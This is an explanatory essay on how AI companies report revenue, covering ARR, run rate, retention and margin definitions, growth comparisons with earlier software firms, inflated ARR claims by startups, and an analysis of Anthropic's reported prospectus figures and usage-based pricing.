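# How fast AI companies grow, and whether their revenue survives a better rival product

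## What annual recurring revenue measures and what it leaves out

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of the subscriptions and contracts a company has in force on a given date. Startups and their investors use it when a business is growing too fast for last year's accounts to be much of a guide. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) constantly quote either ARR or a looser measure called the run rate, which is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. By August 2026 Anthropic's run rate had reportedly passed $65 billion and OpenAI's had reached $40 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Neither figure measures how much of that revenue would remain a year after a rival released a better product.

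Two kinds of company make these announcements. Model companies train AI models and sell access to them. Application companies sell products built largely on AI models, which they often buy from a model company. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, is the usual example. Some companies do both. OpenAI sells developers and businesses access to its GPT models and also sells ChatGPT, while Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and also sells Claude Code, a programming tool. Adding up the industry's revenue can therefore count the same dollar twice, first when a programmer pays the application company and again when the application company pays for the model.

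### The measures, applied to one small company

A hypothetical company shows how the measures differ. In January it has three customers, each paying a subscription of $100,000 a month. On 1 July one customer leaves, another cuts its spending to $60,000 a month, and the third raises its spending to $250,000 a month. In December a new customer pays a one-time $200,000 for a month's trial. Serving all its customers costs the company $1.93 million over the year.

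| Measure | Formula | The company at year-end |
|---|---|---|
| ARR | Monthly subscription revenue in force × 12 | $310,000 × 12 = $3.72 million |
| Run rate | All revenue of the latest month × 12 | $510,000 × 12 = $6.12 million |
| Recognised revenue | Sum of revenue for service delivered in the period | $1.8m + $1.86m + $0.2m = $3.86 million |
| Churn | Revenue from customers who left ÷ starting revenue | $100,000 ÷ $300,000 = 33% |
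| Gross revenue retention | Starting customers' revenue now, ignoring increases ÷ their starting revenue | ($0 + $60,000 + $100,000) ÷ $300,000 = 53% |
| Net revenue retention | Starting customers' revenue now ÷ their starting revenue | $310,000 ÷ $300,000 = 103% |
| Gross margin | (Revenue − direct cost of serving customers) ÷ revenue | ($3.86m − $1.93m) ÷ $3.86m = 50% |

The company could truthfully announce $3.72 million, $6.12 million or $3.86 million if it labelled the figure correctly, but labels give readers little protection. Carta's *What is ARR?*, a guide from a firm that makes software for startups, counts only subscription revenue. Stripe's *What is annual recurring revenue (ARR)?*, from the payments company, treats the annualised run rate as a separate measure, but both measures are abbreviated ARR.

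Retention needs the most care, because net retention can look healthy while customers are leaving. The SaaS Metrics Standards Board writes common definitions for software as a service (SaaS), which is software that customers rent over the internet. In *Gross Revenue Retention (GRR)* (2023), it recommends taking each customer's revenue at the start and end of the period and keeping the smaller of the two. This excludes every increase, so gross retention can't exceed 100%, while net retention counts increases and has no upper limit. In the worked example in Stripe's *Net revenue retention (NRR)*, a company starts January with $100,000 of recurring revenue, loses $5,000 to departures and $2,000 to downgrades, and gains $8,000 from upgrades, which gives net retention of 101%. Its gross retention for the month is 93%, and if every month went the same way, annual gross retention would be about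 42%.

The same caution applies to the net revenue retention of about 900% that *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Anthropic's November 2026 prospectus. The figure would be the same if customers who supplied half of the earlier revenue had all left and the rest had multiplied their spending by eighteen. This extreme case probably didn't happen, but net retention alone can't rule it out.

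Gross margin affects how much a dollar of ARR is worth. Before Anthropic had published its accounts, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, put its gross margin at about 44% in an interview with Lauricella in *How Anthropic makes money*. Microsoft and ServiceNow, both established software companies, have gross margins of around 70%.

### Run rate against a year's revenue

Fast growth opens a wide gap between run rate and revenue. Suppose a company's monthly revenue grows 20% a month and reaches $10 million in December. Its run rate is 12 × $10 million, or $120 million. For the calendar year's revenue, work backwards: November brought in $10 million ÷ 1.2, or $8.3 million, October $6.9 million, and so on down to $1.3 million in January. The twelve months add up to

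$10 million × (1 − 1.2⁻¹²) ÷ (1 − 1.2⁻¹) ≈ $53 million

so the run rate is about two and a quarter times the revenue of the year it closes. At 10% growth a month, the year's revenue would be $75 million. With no growth the two figures would match. Anthropic's 2025 looked a lot like the 20% case: Sacra, which researches private companies, gives a run rate of $9 billion at the end of the year and recognised revenue of $4.585 billion for the whole of it.

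The $120 million run rate is still an accurate figure for what the company would take in over the next year if every month matched December. With another year of 20% monthly growth, it would take in about $475 million. If new sales stopped and revenue fell 5% each month, it would take in about $87 million. The run rate is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell which is most likely.

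Outsiders can check whether a run rate was accurate when the company announced it. After Anthropic brought in $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, The Next Web pointed out in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* that four such quarters make $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate already reported. This suggests the run rate was about right, but it doesn't show how long customers will stay.

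### Why ARR was more informative for earlier software

Garfinkle (2025), in *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty 'ARR'*, described the conventions that investors in SaaS companies had settled on. Customers usually paid for a year at a time for each user, or "seat", and spent more as they added seats. Investors treated the value of signed contracts, ARR and recognised revenue as three separate figures. Typically 80% to 90% of the signed value became ARR, and churn was low.

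Under those conditions, a month's revenue multiplied by twelve was largely money that customers had already agreed to pay. If annual contracts came up for renewal evenly through the year, existing contracts covered roughly half of the next year's revenue. A better rival product would also take time to draw customers away, since most would wait until their renewal date to leave.

A user who pays $20 a month adds $240 to ARR, the same as a user who signs a $240 annual contract, but the monthly user has committed only to the current month. Customers on pay-per-use billing may not have committed to any amount. Model companies bill these customers by the token, a small unit of text, so the bill depends on how much they use the model.

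Anthropic reportedly calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of pay-per-use sales by 13 and adding monthly subscription revenue multiplied by 12. Willison (2026) quotes this formula from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who got it from one unnamed person. If the report is accurate, a customer who runs one unusually large job within those 28 days adds 13 times the job's price to the run rate.

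Most definitions of annual recurring revenue (ARR) exclude usage revenue. Peter Walker, who leads data research at Carta, classifies it as non-recurring in *How Founders Should Talk About Revenue and Commitments* (2026) because nothing guarantees that it will come in next month. Under the Standards Board's *Contracted Annual Recurring Revenue (CARR)* (2022), a usage customer with no minimum commitment adds nothing to contracted ARR, and spending above a minimum doesn't count even after the company has invoiced it. The board also recommends leaving variable usage revenue out of gross retention.

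These rules would exclude much of what a model company earns. Rolfes described Anthropic's revenue to Lauricella as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Businesses supplied roughly 80% of it, and by April 2026 more than 1,000 customers were spending over $1 million on an annualised basis. It would be silly to count all the uncommitted usage as zero, but calling it ARR suggests a commitment that customers haven't made. Combining contracts with expected usage is a compromise, but L.E.K. Consulting's *How AI Is Redefining SaaS Metrics and Forecasting* warns that this can hide volatility. It seems best to read an AI company's run rate as a measure of current demand and to look elsewhere for evidence that the demand will last.

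### How companies stretch the figure

Not all of the confusion is honest. Six venture capitalists told Garfinkle that founders were including pilots (short trials), one-off deals and contracts that hadn't started in their recurring revenue. One had looked at a defence startup whose founder claimed $325,000 of ARR. When the investor asked about the deal, the founder turned out to have a two-week pilot and only an informal assurance that the customer would keep paying. Another investor described startups that announced million-dollar-a-year contracts that the customer could cancel after three months without giving a reason.

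Investors told The Information, a technology news site, about startups whose ARR grew from zero to $2 million in a few months, with the revenue coming from one or two customers. Often the customer was a consulting firm testing whether the product was good enough to resell. According to Palazzolo in *AI Startups Continue to Masquerade as SaaS Businesses*, other startups counted one-off consulting fees as ARR, or pitched investors on their "sales pipeline", the value of deals they might still close.

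A public dispute about contracts with rising prices broke out in April 2026. In an example reported by Digital Today, Scott Stevenson, who runs the legal AI startup Spellbook, described a customer that agrees to pay $1 million in the first year, $2 million in the second and $3 million in the third. He claimed that many companies would immediately announce $3 million of ARR, even though the customer could opt out before paying it. Artificial Lawyer's *Legal Tech* (2026) described a more extreme version, in which a startup wins a law firm's business by charging nothing at first and counts as ARR the $1 million a year that the firm might pay later.

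The Standards Board's formula for contracted ARR includes signed contracts that are not yet in production, so counting them is not wrong in itself. A company with $1.5 million of monthly recurring revenue and $400,000 of such annual contracts has contracted ARR of ($1.5 million × 12) + $400,000, or $18.4 million. But the board counts only one year forward in a multi-year deal. Under that rule, Stevenson's contract adds $1 million when the customer signs it, and the free first year adds nothing. Reporting the third-year price as ARR does not meet even this more generous definition.

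There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of how common these practices are. The investors spoke anonymously and didn't name the offenders, and Stevenson has competitors of his own. Their accounts establish that the practices exist, but don't justify discounting every AI company's revenue by a standard amount.

Companies have said little on the record in their defence. One unnamed legal technology company told Artificial Lawyer that it tracks both ARR and contracted ARR, and that they differ by less than 5%. Richard Tromans, the site's founder, thinks startups may be misleading people unintentionally, since ARR has no formally agreed definition. He adds that the startups now publishing their figures would look impressive even on the most conservative count. He is partly right about the definition. The Standards Board had published one for contracted ARR by 2022, but private companies can ignore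 it, and L.E.K. Consulting found that even listed software companies define ARR in different ways.

The economist Anton Korinek suggested to Garfinkle that investors with too much money to place also want high ARR, because it justifies the high valuations they are already eager to pay. One venture capitalist partly blamed Y Combinator, the best-known startup training programme, for teaching founders what to say. Its chief executive, Garry Tan, has since published a stricter list, which Walker shared. It says that letters of intent and unpaid pilots are not revenue, and that ARR means money that customers are invoiced for and pay every month or year.

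Even honestly reported revenue can be hard to compare between companies. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft resell AI models and keep part of the price. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20, a model company that books the sale gross reports $100, while one that books it net reports $80. Anthropic reportedly books some of these sales gross, while OpenAI books certain ones net, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. The $65 billion and $40 billion figures may therefore not be directly comparable.

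Payment records avoid some of these problems because they show money that customers actually spent. In *As AI investors fret over ROI, these startups attracted serious cash*, Garfinkle (2025) used card and bill payments from more than 35,000 customers of the finance company Brex. Those customers' spending on Cursor rose 1,000% in a year. Such data cover only Brex's customers, and a payment for a pilot looks much like any other payment.

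### Losing the lead and losing revenue

Suppose a company earns $5 billion a year, half of a $10 billion market, when a rival launches a better product. A year later the rival leads the product category and the company's share has fallen to a quarter, but the market has grown to $30 billion, so the company's revenue has risen to $7.5 billion. If the market had stayed at $10 billion, the same fall in share would have cut its revenue in half.

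Market share, measured the same way for both companies, can settle whether a company loses its lead after a rival's launch. Total revenue gives only part of the answer to whether the company also loses revenue, because new customers can make up for old ones who left. The rest of the answer requires tracking the customers the company had on the day of the launch and how much they were still paying a year later.

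## How fast AI companies reach large revenue, compared with earlier software companies

Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds websites and apps from written instructions, had ARR of $100 million in July 2025 and more than $400 million by March 2026, according to Rike and Buchanan's *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth* (2026). At least three-quarters of its March revenue was therefore less than eight months old, too new to have come up for an annual renewal. Published estimates of how unusual this speed is vary widely, mostly because they use different companies, revenue thresholds and starting dates.

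### The first few million dollars

Stripe handles payments for a large share of young software companies, so it can measure revenue without relying on founders' announcements. In its annual letter, Stripe (2025) compared the 100 AI companies that had the most revenue on its platform in 2024 with the 100 SaaS companies that had the most in 2018. The median AI company took 24 months to reach $5 million in annualised revenue, compared with 37 months for the median SaaS company.

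Stripe's chart stops at $5 million, and its press release, carried by FF News (2025), also gives the 13-month difference for that milestone. The leading AI companies reached $5 million about one and a half times as fast as the leading SaaS companies. Some later accounts apply Stripe's numbers to $100 million instead. TBPN Digest (2025), for instance, says the AI companies reached $100 million in 24 months.

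An earlier Stripe comparison, from 2024, measured growth from a company's first sale. Wing, a venture capital firm, reports that the AI companies took a median of 11 months to reach $1 million of annualised revenue, against nearly 15 for the SaaS companies. Indie Hackers, a site for founders, adds that the AI companies took about 20 months to reach $30 million, which doesn't fit with the letter's figure of 24 months to reach $5 million. The letter's chart doesn't give its starting event, which may be earlier than the first sale, or the $30 million median may cover only the companies that had reached that level. Either way, it would be a mistake to combine the two comparisons into one growth curve.

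*What “Working” Means in the Era of AI Apps* (Moore and Andrusko, 2025) covers less exceptional startups, using data from hundreds of companies that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had seen over 18 months. The median company selling to businesses passed $2 million of ARR in its first year, and the median consumer company reached $4.2 million. SaaStr, a publication for software founders, puts the business startups' ARR after 12 months at $1.2 million for the bottom quartile, $2.1 million for the median and $5.3 million for the top quartile. Before AI, a common benchmark for the best business startups was $1 million in the first 12 months.

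*Top 25 % AI startups reach $5+ million ARR in 12 months* (2025) points out that Andreessen Horowitz sorted each column of the table behind these numbers separately, so a row doesn't describe one group of companies. SaaStr read across the rows and concluded that the fastest-growing startups raise the least money, which the table can't support.

The "less exceptional" companies are still a selected group. The figures cover companies that the firm had "spent significant time with", and a venture capital firm spends little time with startups that show little promise. Moore and Andrusko also compare a measured median with an old rule of thumb, rather than with a matching sample of earlier companies.

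The 2026 updates suggest faster growth, but they mostly report growth rates, so they don't replace the 24-month figure or the first-year medians. In the Stripe conference talk *Inside the AI economy*, Maia Josebachvili, who runs Stripe's AI sales, said that the top AI companies had grown 120% in 2025 and were growing 175% so far in 2026. a16z's *The State of Markets* (2026) reports that AI companies are growing 2.5 times as fast as traditional software companies while spending much less on sales and marketing. Stripe also reported that twice as many companies reached $10 million of ARR within three months of launch in 2025 as in 2024. But that count covers every kind of new business, and a record number of businesses joined Stripe in 2025, so the share reaching $10 million must have less than doubled.

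### The first $100 million

Bessemer Venture Partners, another investor, found much larger differences. In *The State of AI 2025*, Bennett, Goldberg and colleagues studied 20 fast-growing AI startups, including Cursor, and called the ten fastest "supernovas" and the others "shooting stars". The slides by Dholakia, Droesch and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, compare both groups with the best private cloud software companies of earlier years.

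| Bessemer's averages | ARR by year | Time to $100 million | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supernovas | $40m, $125m | 1.5 years | About 25%, often negative |
| AI shooting stars | $3m, $12m, $40m, $103m | 4 years | About 60% |
| Top earlier cloud companies | Not given | About 7 years | Not given |

The supernovas were nearly five times as fast as the earlier companies, and the shooting stars almost twice as fast. But the supernovas had much lower gross margins. A 25% margin on $125 million of revenue leaves about $31 million to pay for everything other than serving customers, while a shooting star's 60% margin on $103 million leaves about $62 million. Bennett and colleagues call the supernovas both the most exciting and the most terrifying startups they see, because revenue that arrives this quickly may reflect low switching costs or novelty. They expect shooting stars to matter more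 in the long run.

Bessemer's newer data come from the AI 100, a list of private companies that it published in November 2026. *The Top Private AI-Native Companies Are Worth Over $3.5+ Trillion Combined* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that ARR at these companies grew by an average of 480% in a year, while companies on Bessemer's older Cloud 100 list had typically grown 55% to 100% a year. The median, 275%, is a better guide because a few extreme companies can pull up the average. A company growing 275% nearly quadruples its revenue in a year, roughly the early pace of a shooting star. *The AI 100* (Bessemer Venture Partners and Newcomer, 2026) describes the ranking as "part art, part science" and lists revenue among the criteria, so the ranking partly selected for high growth.

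The table below shows the overlap between the two eras by comparing five AI companies, including the legal AI company Harvey, with four earlier software companies: Salesforce (sales software), Slack (workplace messaging), Zoom (video calls) and Snowflake (data storage and analysis). The older companies' figures come from their annual accounts, while most of the AI companies' figures come from their own announcements.

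| Company | Clock starts | First milestone | Later milestone | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | Launch, November 2024 | $100m, July 2025 | $400m, March 2026 | ARR, as announced |
| Harvey | Founding, 2022 | $100m, August 2025 | – | ARR, as announced |
| Cursor | Launch of the editor, 2023 | $100m, by February 2025 | $1bn, November 2025 | Run rate |
| OpenAI | First ChatGPT subscriptions, February 2023 | $2bn, end of 2023 | $40bn, August 2026 | Run rate |
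| Anthropic | No revenue yet, January 2023 | $1bn, about two years later | $65bn, August 2026 | Run rate |
| Salesforce | Launch, February 2000 | $176m, year to January 2005 | $1.08bn, year to January 2009 | Recognised revenue |
| Slack | Launch, February 2014 | $105m, year to January 2017 | $903m, year to January 2021 | Recognised revenue |
| Zoom | Launch, January 2013 | $151m, year to January 2018 | $2.65bn, year to January 2021 | Recognised revenue |
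| Snowflake | General release, June 2015 | $265m, year to January 2020 | $1.22bn, year to January 2022 | Recognised revenue |

A run rate reaches any given threshold before a full year's revenue does, so the table makes the AI companies look faster by comparison than they were. Slack's revenue was roughly doubling each year, and at that pace its run rate would have passed $100 million about six months before its annual revenue did, or about two and a half years after launch. Harvey took about as long. Buchanan's list of fast companies also includes Wiz, a cloud security business that took roughly 18 months and announced its $100 million in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Reaching $100 million in two or three years was rare but possible before the AI boom.

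After reaching $1 billion in revenue, the largest AI companies have grown faster than the older companies did. PitchBook (2026) estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion early in 2026, and it reportedly passed $65 billion in August. Salesforce took four years to grow from $176 million to $1.08 billion, which is a smaller multiple from a far smaller base.

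### When the clock starts

How long Cursor took to reach $100 million depends heavily on the starting date. Stripe's letter gives three years, Moore and Andrusko say it happened in the company's first year, and Buchanan lists both 12 and 20 months. All of these could be defensible. The company dates from 2022 and its editor from 2023, so the three-year figure runs roughly from founding and the 20-month figure roughly from release. The 12-month figure probably starts when Cursor began earning meaningful revenue.

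Replit, which makes software for writing and running programs online, is a more extreme case. Buchanan says it reached $100 million in about five and a half months. But Josebachvili described Replit as a company almost a decade old that changed its product and pricing when AI agents became good at programming. The five-and-a-half-month figure leaves out years in which Replit built its technology and found its first users.

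Bessemer's comparison may have the same problem. It counts the AI startups' years from the start of commercial sales, but the slides don't show when the cloud companies' seven years begin. Zoom spent about two years building its product before launch, and Snowflake spent about three. If the seven years include this development time, the shooting stars' advantage largely disappears, though the supernovas are still far ahead.

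### Why customers arrive quickly, and how easily they can leave

A programmer can sign up for a new AI coding tool with an email address, try it on a work problem and have an answer within minutes. Business software of the Salesforce generation usually needed the customer's data, some configuration and a training session before anyone could tell whether it was useful. A quick trial removes most of the risk of trying a new supplier, but it also makes it just as easy to try a rival, because the programmer can give both tools the same problem and compare the answers.

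An employee who likes an AI tool can pay for it by card, perhaps $20 a month, without asking the purchasing department. Cursor began this way in 2023, selling directly to developers, and later added a sales team for large companies. The vendor gets revenue on the first day, but the customer commits to only a month. Inertia helps the vendor a little, since the subscription runs until somebody remembers to cancel it. That protects a $20 subscription better than a $200,000 bill that a finance director looks at every month.

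A product that runs in a browser leaves customers little or nothing to install, so a company can sell it almost anywhere from the start. Stripe's data suggest that AI companies do so. The AI companies it tracked in 2025 sold into 42 countries in their first year, compared with 25 for the fastest-growing SaaS companies a few years earlier, and the top AI companies earned 48% of their revenue outside their home market. Selling in more countries doesn't make any one customer more likely to leave.

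Bennett and colleagues argue that AI can now move a company's records from an old system to a new one in a day, which makes traditional lock-in "nearly obsolete". They invest in the startups that would benefit, so it seems sensible to discount their claim somewhat. If they are right, though, a startup that used AI to win a customer from Salesforce could lose that customer to a newer startup in the same way.

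Businesses probably have money set aside for trying AI, and when these budgets grow fast, a startup can win a customer without persuading it to drop another supplier. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and an investor in Anthropic, estimates in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that businesses' spending on AI has reached $177 billion, more than four times the level of a year earlier. In late 2025, the firm had already counted at least ten AI products with more than $1 billion of ARR and fifty with more than $100 million (Menlo Ventures, 2025).

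Customers can also quickly stop spending on AI products they are only trying out. Standard Metrics makes software that startups use to report to their investors. Its *Private Market Report 2025 Year in Review* (2026) found that the growth advantage of small AI companies disappeared for 18 months and then came back sharply. The report's preferred explanation is that customers bought early, paused to work out what was useful, and then started spending again. This is only one reading of the data, but it fits the timing better than a steady improvement in the companies would.

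However, a growing budget can pay for several suppliers. In the survey for ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI*, companies building AI products used an average of 3.1 model providers, up from 2.8 six months earlier. A customer with several providers can try a better rival by moving some of its work, and the original supplier may keep the rest.

Fast revenue growth also requires a good enough product, and products sometimes become good enough suddenly. About a third of the consumer companies in Moore and Andrusko's sample had raised significant funding to train their own models, and many saw revenue jump after a new model came out, then sometimes level off until the next one. Replit's growth followed a similar jump in the ability of coding agents. A new ability creates a use that no earlier supplier served, so the first company to offer it has no incumbent to displace. Whether customers stay depends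 on who else gets the ability. An application company that rents its model can expect competitors to rent the same one, or the supplier to build a competing product, as Cursor's supplier Anthropic did with Claude Code.

Some of the speed comes from low prices. Bennett and colleagues report that startups in crowded markets push their margins close to zero or below to win customers. Carta's *7 Years to 100M ARR Used to Be Gold Now Its Bronze* comments that it is "easy to sell dollars for 90 cents". Customers who came for a subsidised price have a reason to leave when the subsidy ends, or when a rival with more investor funding offers a bigger one. Subsidised pricing may be becoming less common. SaaStr, citing ICONIQ's research, puts the average gross margin on AI products at 45% in 2025 and a projected 53% in 2026. Usage billing can also raise existing customers' spending without another sale.

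### How much of the gap is real

Nearly all of these benchmarks start with companies that succeeded. Ustinov (2026), in *Reaching $100M in Revenue As AI Sales-Led B2B*, looks for a common method in 17 AI companies that reached $100 million of ARR in under three years, but without the companies that used the same method and failed, we can't tell how well it works. Andreessen Horowitz's medians have a subtler version of this problem. The median US startup raising a Series A, usually its first large funding round, had about $1 million of ARR in 2021 and $2.8 million in 2025, according to Silicon Valley Bank data that Walker (2026) shares in *1M ARR No Longer Gets You Series A Meetings in 2025*. If investors now wait for more revenue before they take a company seriously, the companies they know well will seem to grow faster even if startups in general haven't changed. Investors may also be requiring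 more revenue because startups do grow faster, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

Stripe's comparison handles survivorship better because it takes the top 100 companies in both groups, but it doesn't account for their ages. An AI company that started selling after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 had at most 25 months to reach $5 million by the end of 2024, whereas a SaaS company on the 2018 list could have taken ten years. The largest companies in a young industry are bound to have grown quickly, since slower ones haven't had time to become large. A fairer test would measure what share of all companies that began selling in a given year reached $5 million within two years. Stripe presumably has the data for this, but its published figures don't include it.

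Adjusting for inflation changes the comparison little. US consumer prices rose about 25% between 2018 and 2024, so the AI companies would have needed about $6.25 million to match $5 million in 2018. At 10% growth a month, going from $5 million to $6.25 million takes a little over two months, which would cut the 13-month gap to about 11. Salesforce reached about $100 million of yearly revenue in early 2004, worth about $170 million in mid-2025 money. At the rate Lovable was growing, it would have added the extra $70 million in about three months.

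The publishers of these figures have a financial stake in AI companies. Bennett and colleagues disclose that Bessemer has invested more than $1 billion in AI startups, and Andreessen Horowitz's figures also serve as advice to founders it might fund. Stripe earns money when its customers do. Axios' *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (2026) reports that the share of Stripe's revenue from AI and cryptocurrency companies more than doubled in a year, and that Stripe paid more than $8 billion for OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Any bias is more likely to come from which samples get published and which failures go uncounted than from false numbers. Bessemer, for example, published the supernovas' poor margins beside their growth, which a pure sales pitch would have left out.

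Standard Metrics offers the best available check, because it covers more than 10,000 startups and compares AI companies with others in the same quarter. Comparing within a quarter removes the effects of inflation and of most changes since 2018 in how businesses buy software. Standard Metrics groups companies by current revenue and measures their growth over the previous year.

| Revenue growth, year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | AI companies | Other companies |
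|---|---|---|
| $1–20 million of annualised revenue: median | 73% | 39% |
| $1–20 million: threshold for the top tenth | 684% | 388% |
| Above $20 million: median | 30% | 27% |
| Above $20 million: threshold for the top tenth | 262% | 211% |

Among companies with less than $20 million in revenue, those with an AI product grow much faster than those without, and the advantage isn't limited to a few top performers. Above $20 million, the median AI company grows only slightly faster, and the advantage is mainly among the fastest growers. Similarly, *State of Markets* (George, 2026) found that growth in 2025 rose far more for the top quarter and top tenth of companies than for the rest. The top tenth of companies without an AI product also grew fast, and many of them were tripling their revenue.

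The sample still loses companies that close or leave the platform, and it ends before the acceleration that Stripe reported for 2026. More importantly, most of the companies above $20 million predate the current AI boom, so their median growth of 30% may poorly predict growth at the younger companies now approaching that size. If the younger companies keep growing at about 73% after they cross $20 million, the median for larger AI companies should start to rise relative to the rest.

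## Usage-based pricing: how spending grows and what it costs to serve

A programmer who asks Claude a question might send the model 2,000 tokens and get 500 back. Sacra's *Anthropic* lists the prices for Opus 5.5, one of the stronger models, as $4 per million tokens sent and $20 per million received, so the question costs 1.8 cents. If the programmer instead asks an agent to fix a bug, the agent reads files, edits them, runs tests and tries again, calling the model at each step. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the agent must resend the instructions, the open files and the results so far each time. Forty calls that average 50,000 tokens sent and 1,000 received cost $8.80 at list price. Anthropic charges less for text it has recently processed. If that discount cut the price of the text sent by three-quarters, fixing the bug would still cost $2.80, about 155 times as much as the question.

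At ten such tasks a working day, the programmer runs up about $560 a month. An employer with 500 of these programmers pays $280,000 a month, and the bill doubles without any new users if each programmer hands over twenty tasks a day. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, told Lauricella that Anthropic's growth comes from customers running more agents, which complete more steps and use more tokens per task. Rolfes expects usage billing to replace Anthropic's subscriptions eventually.

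The employer could also cut its bill and remain an Anthropic customer by moving simpler tasks to Sonnet 5.5, which costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5, or to a rival's model. Some organisations have already cut back because of the cost, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. The number of customers who leave a company that bills by usage is therefore a poor guide to how much revenue it loses.

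### Customers, tokens and prices

Usage revenue is the product of three numbers:

revenue = customers × tokens per customer × average price per token

If a company doubles its customers, each customer uses five times as many tokens, and the average price per token falls 30%, revenue rises to 2 × 5 × 0.7 = 7 times its old level. If the price halves, total usage has to double to keep revenue the same.

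Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, makes part of this calculation possible. Anthropic filed the prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that higher usage drove the growth, and that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts took away about $600 million.

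At the old prices, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion instead of $17.0 billion. Volume grew about 52% and the average price fell about 3.4%, which together produced the reported 47% growth. Subscribers don't pay by the token, so the usage price probably fell by closer to 4%. The $600 million difference may overstate what the price cuts cost Anthropic, because some customers would have used fewer tokens at the higher price.

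The 52% includes new customers, existing customers who used more, and any shift towards more expensive models. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. More than 1,900 of them had spent over $1 million, and about 250 had spent over $10 million. According to Sacra, the 11,900 supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of the twelve months' revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers averaged about $230 for the year, close to the $240 that a $20 monthly subscription costs over a year.

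Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from usage billed by volume and 21% from subscriptions. Most of its revenue therefore depends on how much a few thousand businesses use its models each month.

The five largest customers supplied about 25% of nine-month revenue, or $8.3 billion, though none supplied more than 10%. Their share of third-quarter revenue was 21%, which implies about 29% in the first half if the same five customers are counted in both figures. If their share was also 29% in the second quarter, their spending rose from roughly $3.4 billion in that quarter to $3.6 billion in the third, while everyone else's rose by more than 60%. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, but they suggest that the largest customers' spending had nearly stopped growing.

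Anthropic could also choose to give up some revenue. It estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of revenue, or about $2 billion, over the nine months.

### The slowdown in the third quarter

The table combines Rijo's and Sacra's figures. The figures for the fourth quarter of 2025, the first quarter's operating loss and the first two compute figures come from subtracting or dividing published totals.

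| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Dollars added | Compute and infrastructure | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.04bn | 48% | $0.66bn | – | – |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73bn | 132% | $2.69bn | about $3.4bn | –$1.67bn |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56bn | 144% | $6.82bn | about $5.6bn | +$0.97bn |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96bn | 47% | $5.40bn | $9.86bn | –$0.57bn |

Anthropic added fewer dollars in the third quarter than in the second, so the usual decline in percentage growth as a company gets bigger can't fully explain the slowdown. Its quarterly growth of 47% is still about the same as at the end of 2025, so the first half of 2026 looks like the exception.

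Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown mostly on the products. Users disliked several releases of Claude Opus, Anthropic's Fable model had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. If he is right about the products, the quarter is an early example of a model company losing ground to a rival while its revenue keeps rising. But we can't tell from the revenue total whether the cause was the products, the season, or a third possibility, that the customers keenest on coding agents had by then finished rolling them out.

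Anthropic also paid extra during the quarter to get computing capacity at short notice. This suggests it did not expect demand to fall, though it may have wanted the capacity for training.

### The run rate beside the accounts

Willison (2026) collected the run rates that Anthropic announced up to May, and the table shows them next to figures from Anthropic's accounts. Axios dates the reported $65 billion to the end of July.

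| Run rate | Recognised revenue of the same quarter × 4 |
|---|---|
| About $9bn, end of December 2025 | $8.2bn |
| Over $30bn, early April 2026 | $46.2bn |
| Over $47bn, May 2026 | $46.2bn |
| $65bn, end of July 2026 | $67.8bn |

The early April figure is well below the second quarter's average because revenue was growing so fast. The end-of-July figure, however, is very close to the average for its quarter. A run rate of $65 billion means about $179 million a day. If Anthropic earned that much every day in July, it earned about $187 million a day in August and September, only 5% more. Between May and the end of July, the run rate had risen by 38%.

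This estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the reported run rate was 5% higher than July's revenue in the accounts, then revenue in August and September was 13% above July's. Either way, growth had slowed sharply by late summer, and someone who knew only that the run rate had passed $65 billion would have missed the slowdown.

Growth may have recovered since. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October, and Mowshowitz also expects faster growth in the fourth quarter. But Anthropic left the space for its October run rate blank in the amendment that added its third-quarter results.

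### What net retention of 900% can show

Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% shows that most of its growth came from existing customers. Its customers paid $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If Anthropic measured retention on third-quarter revenue and included all its customers, the same customers would have paid nine times as much a year later, or $12.4 billion. Customers who had arrived since would have paid about $4.5 billion, so nearly three-quarters of the latest quarter's revenue would have come from customers who were already paying a year earlier. It would be hard to grow this much by signing up companies for short trials.

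These customers may not keep increasing their spending. Claude Code went on sale in February 2025, so many businesses were probably still trying it out that summer. A bank with 1,800 programmers might have started with 200 of them and then given the tool to everyone. Its spending would rise ninefold even if each programmer used the tool no more than before, but the bank can only do this once. If all of Anthropic's old customers multiplied their spending by nine again, they would be paying about $450 billion a year, two and a half times Menlo Ventures' estimate of what all businesses now spend on AI.

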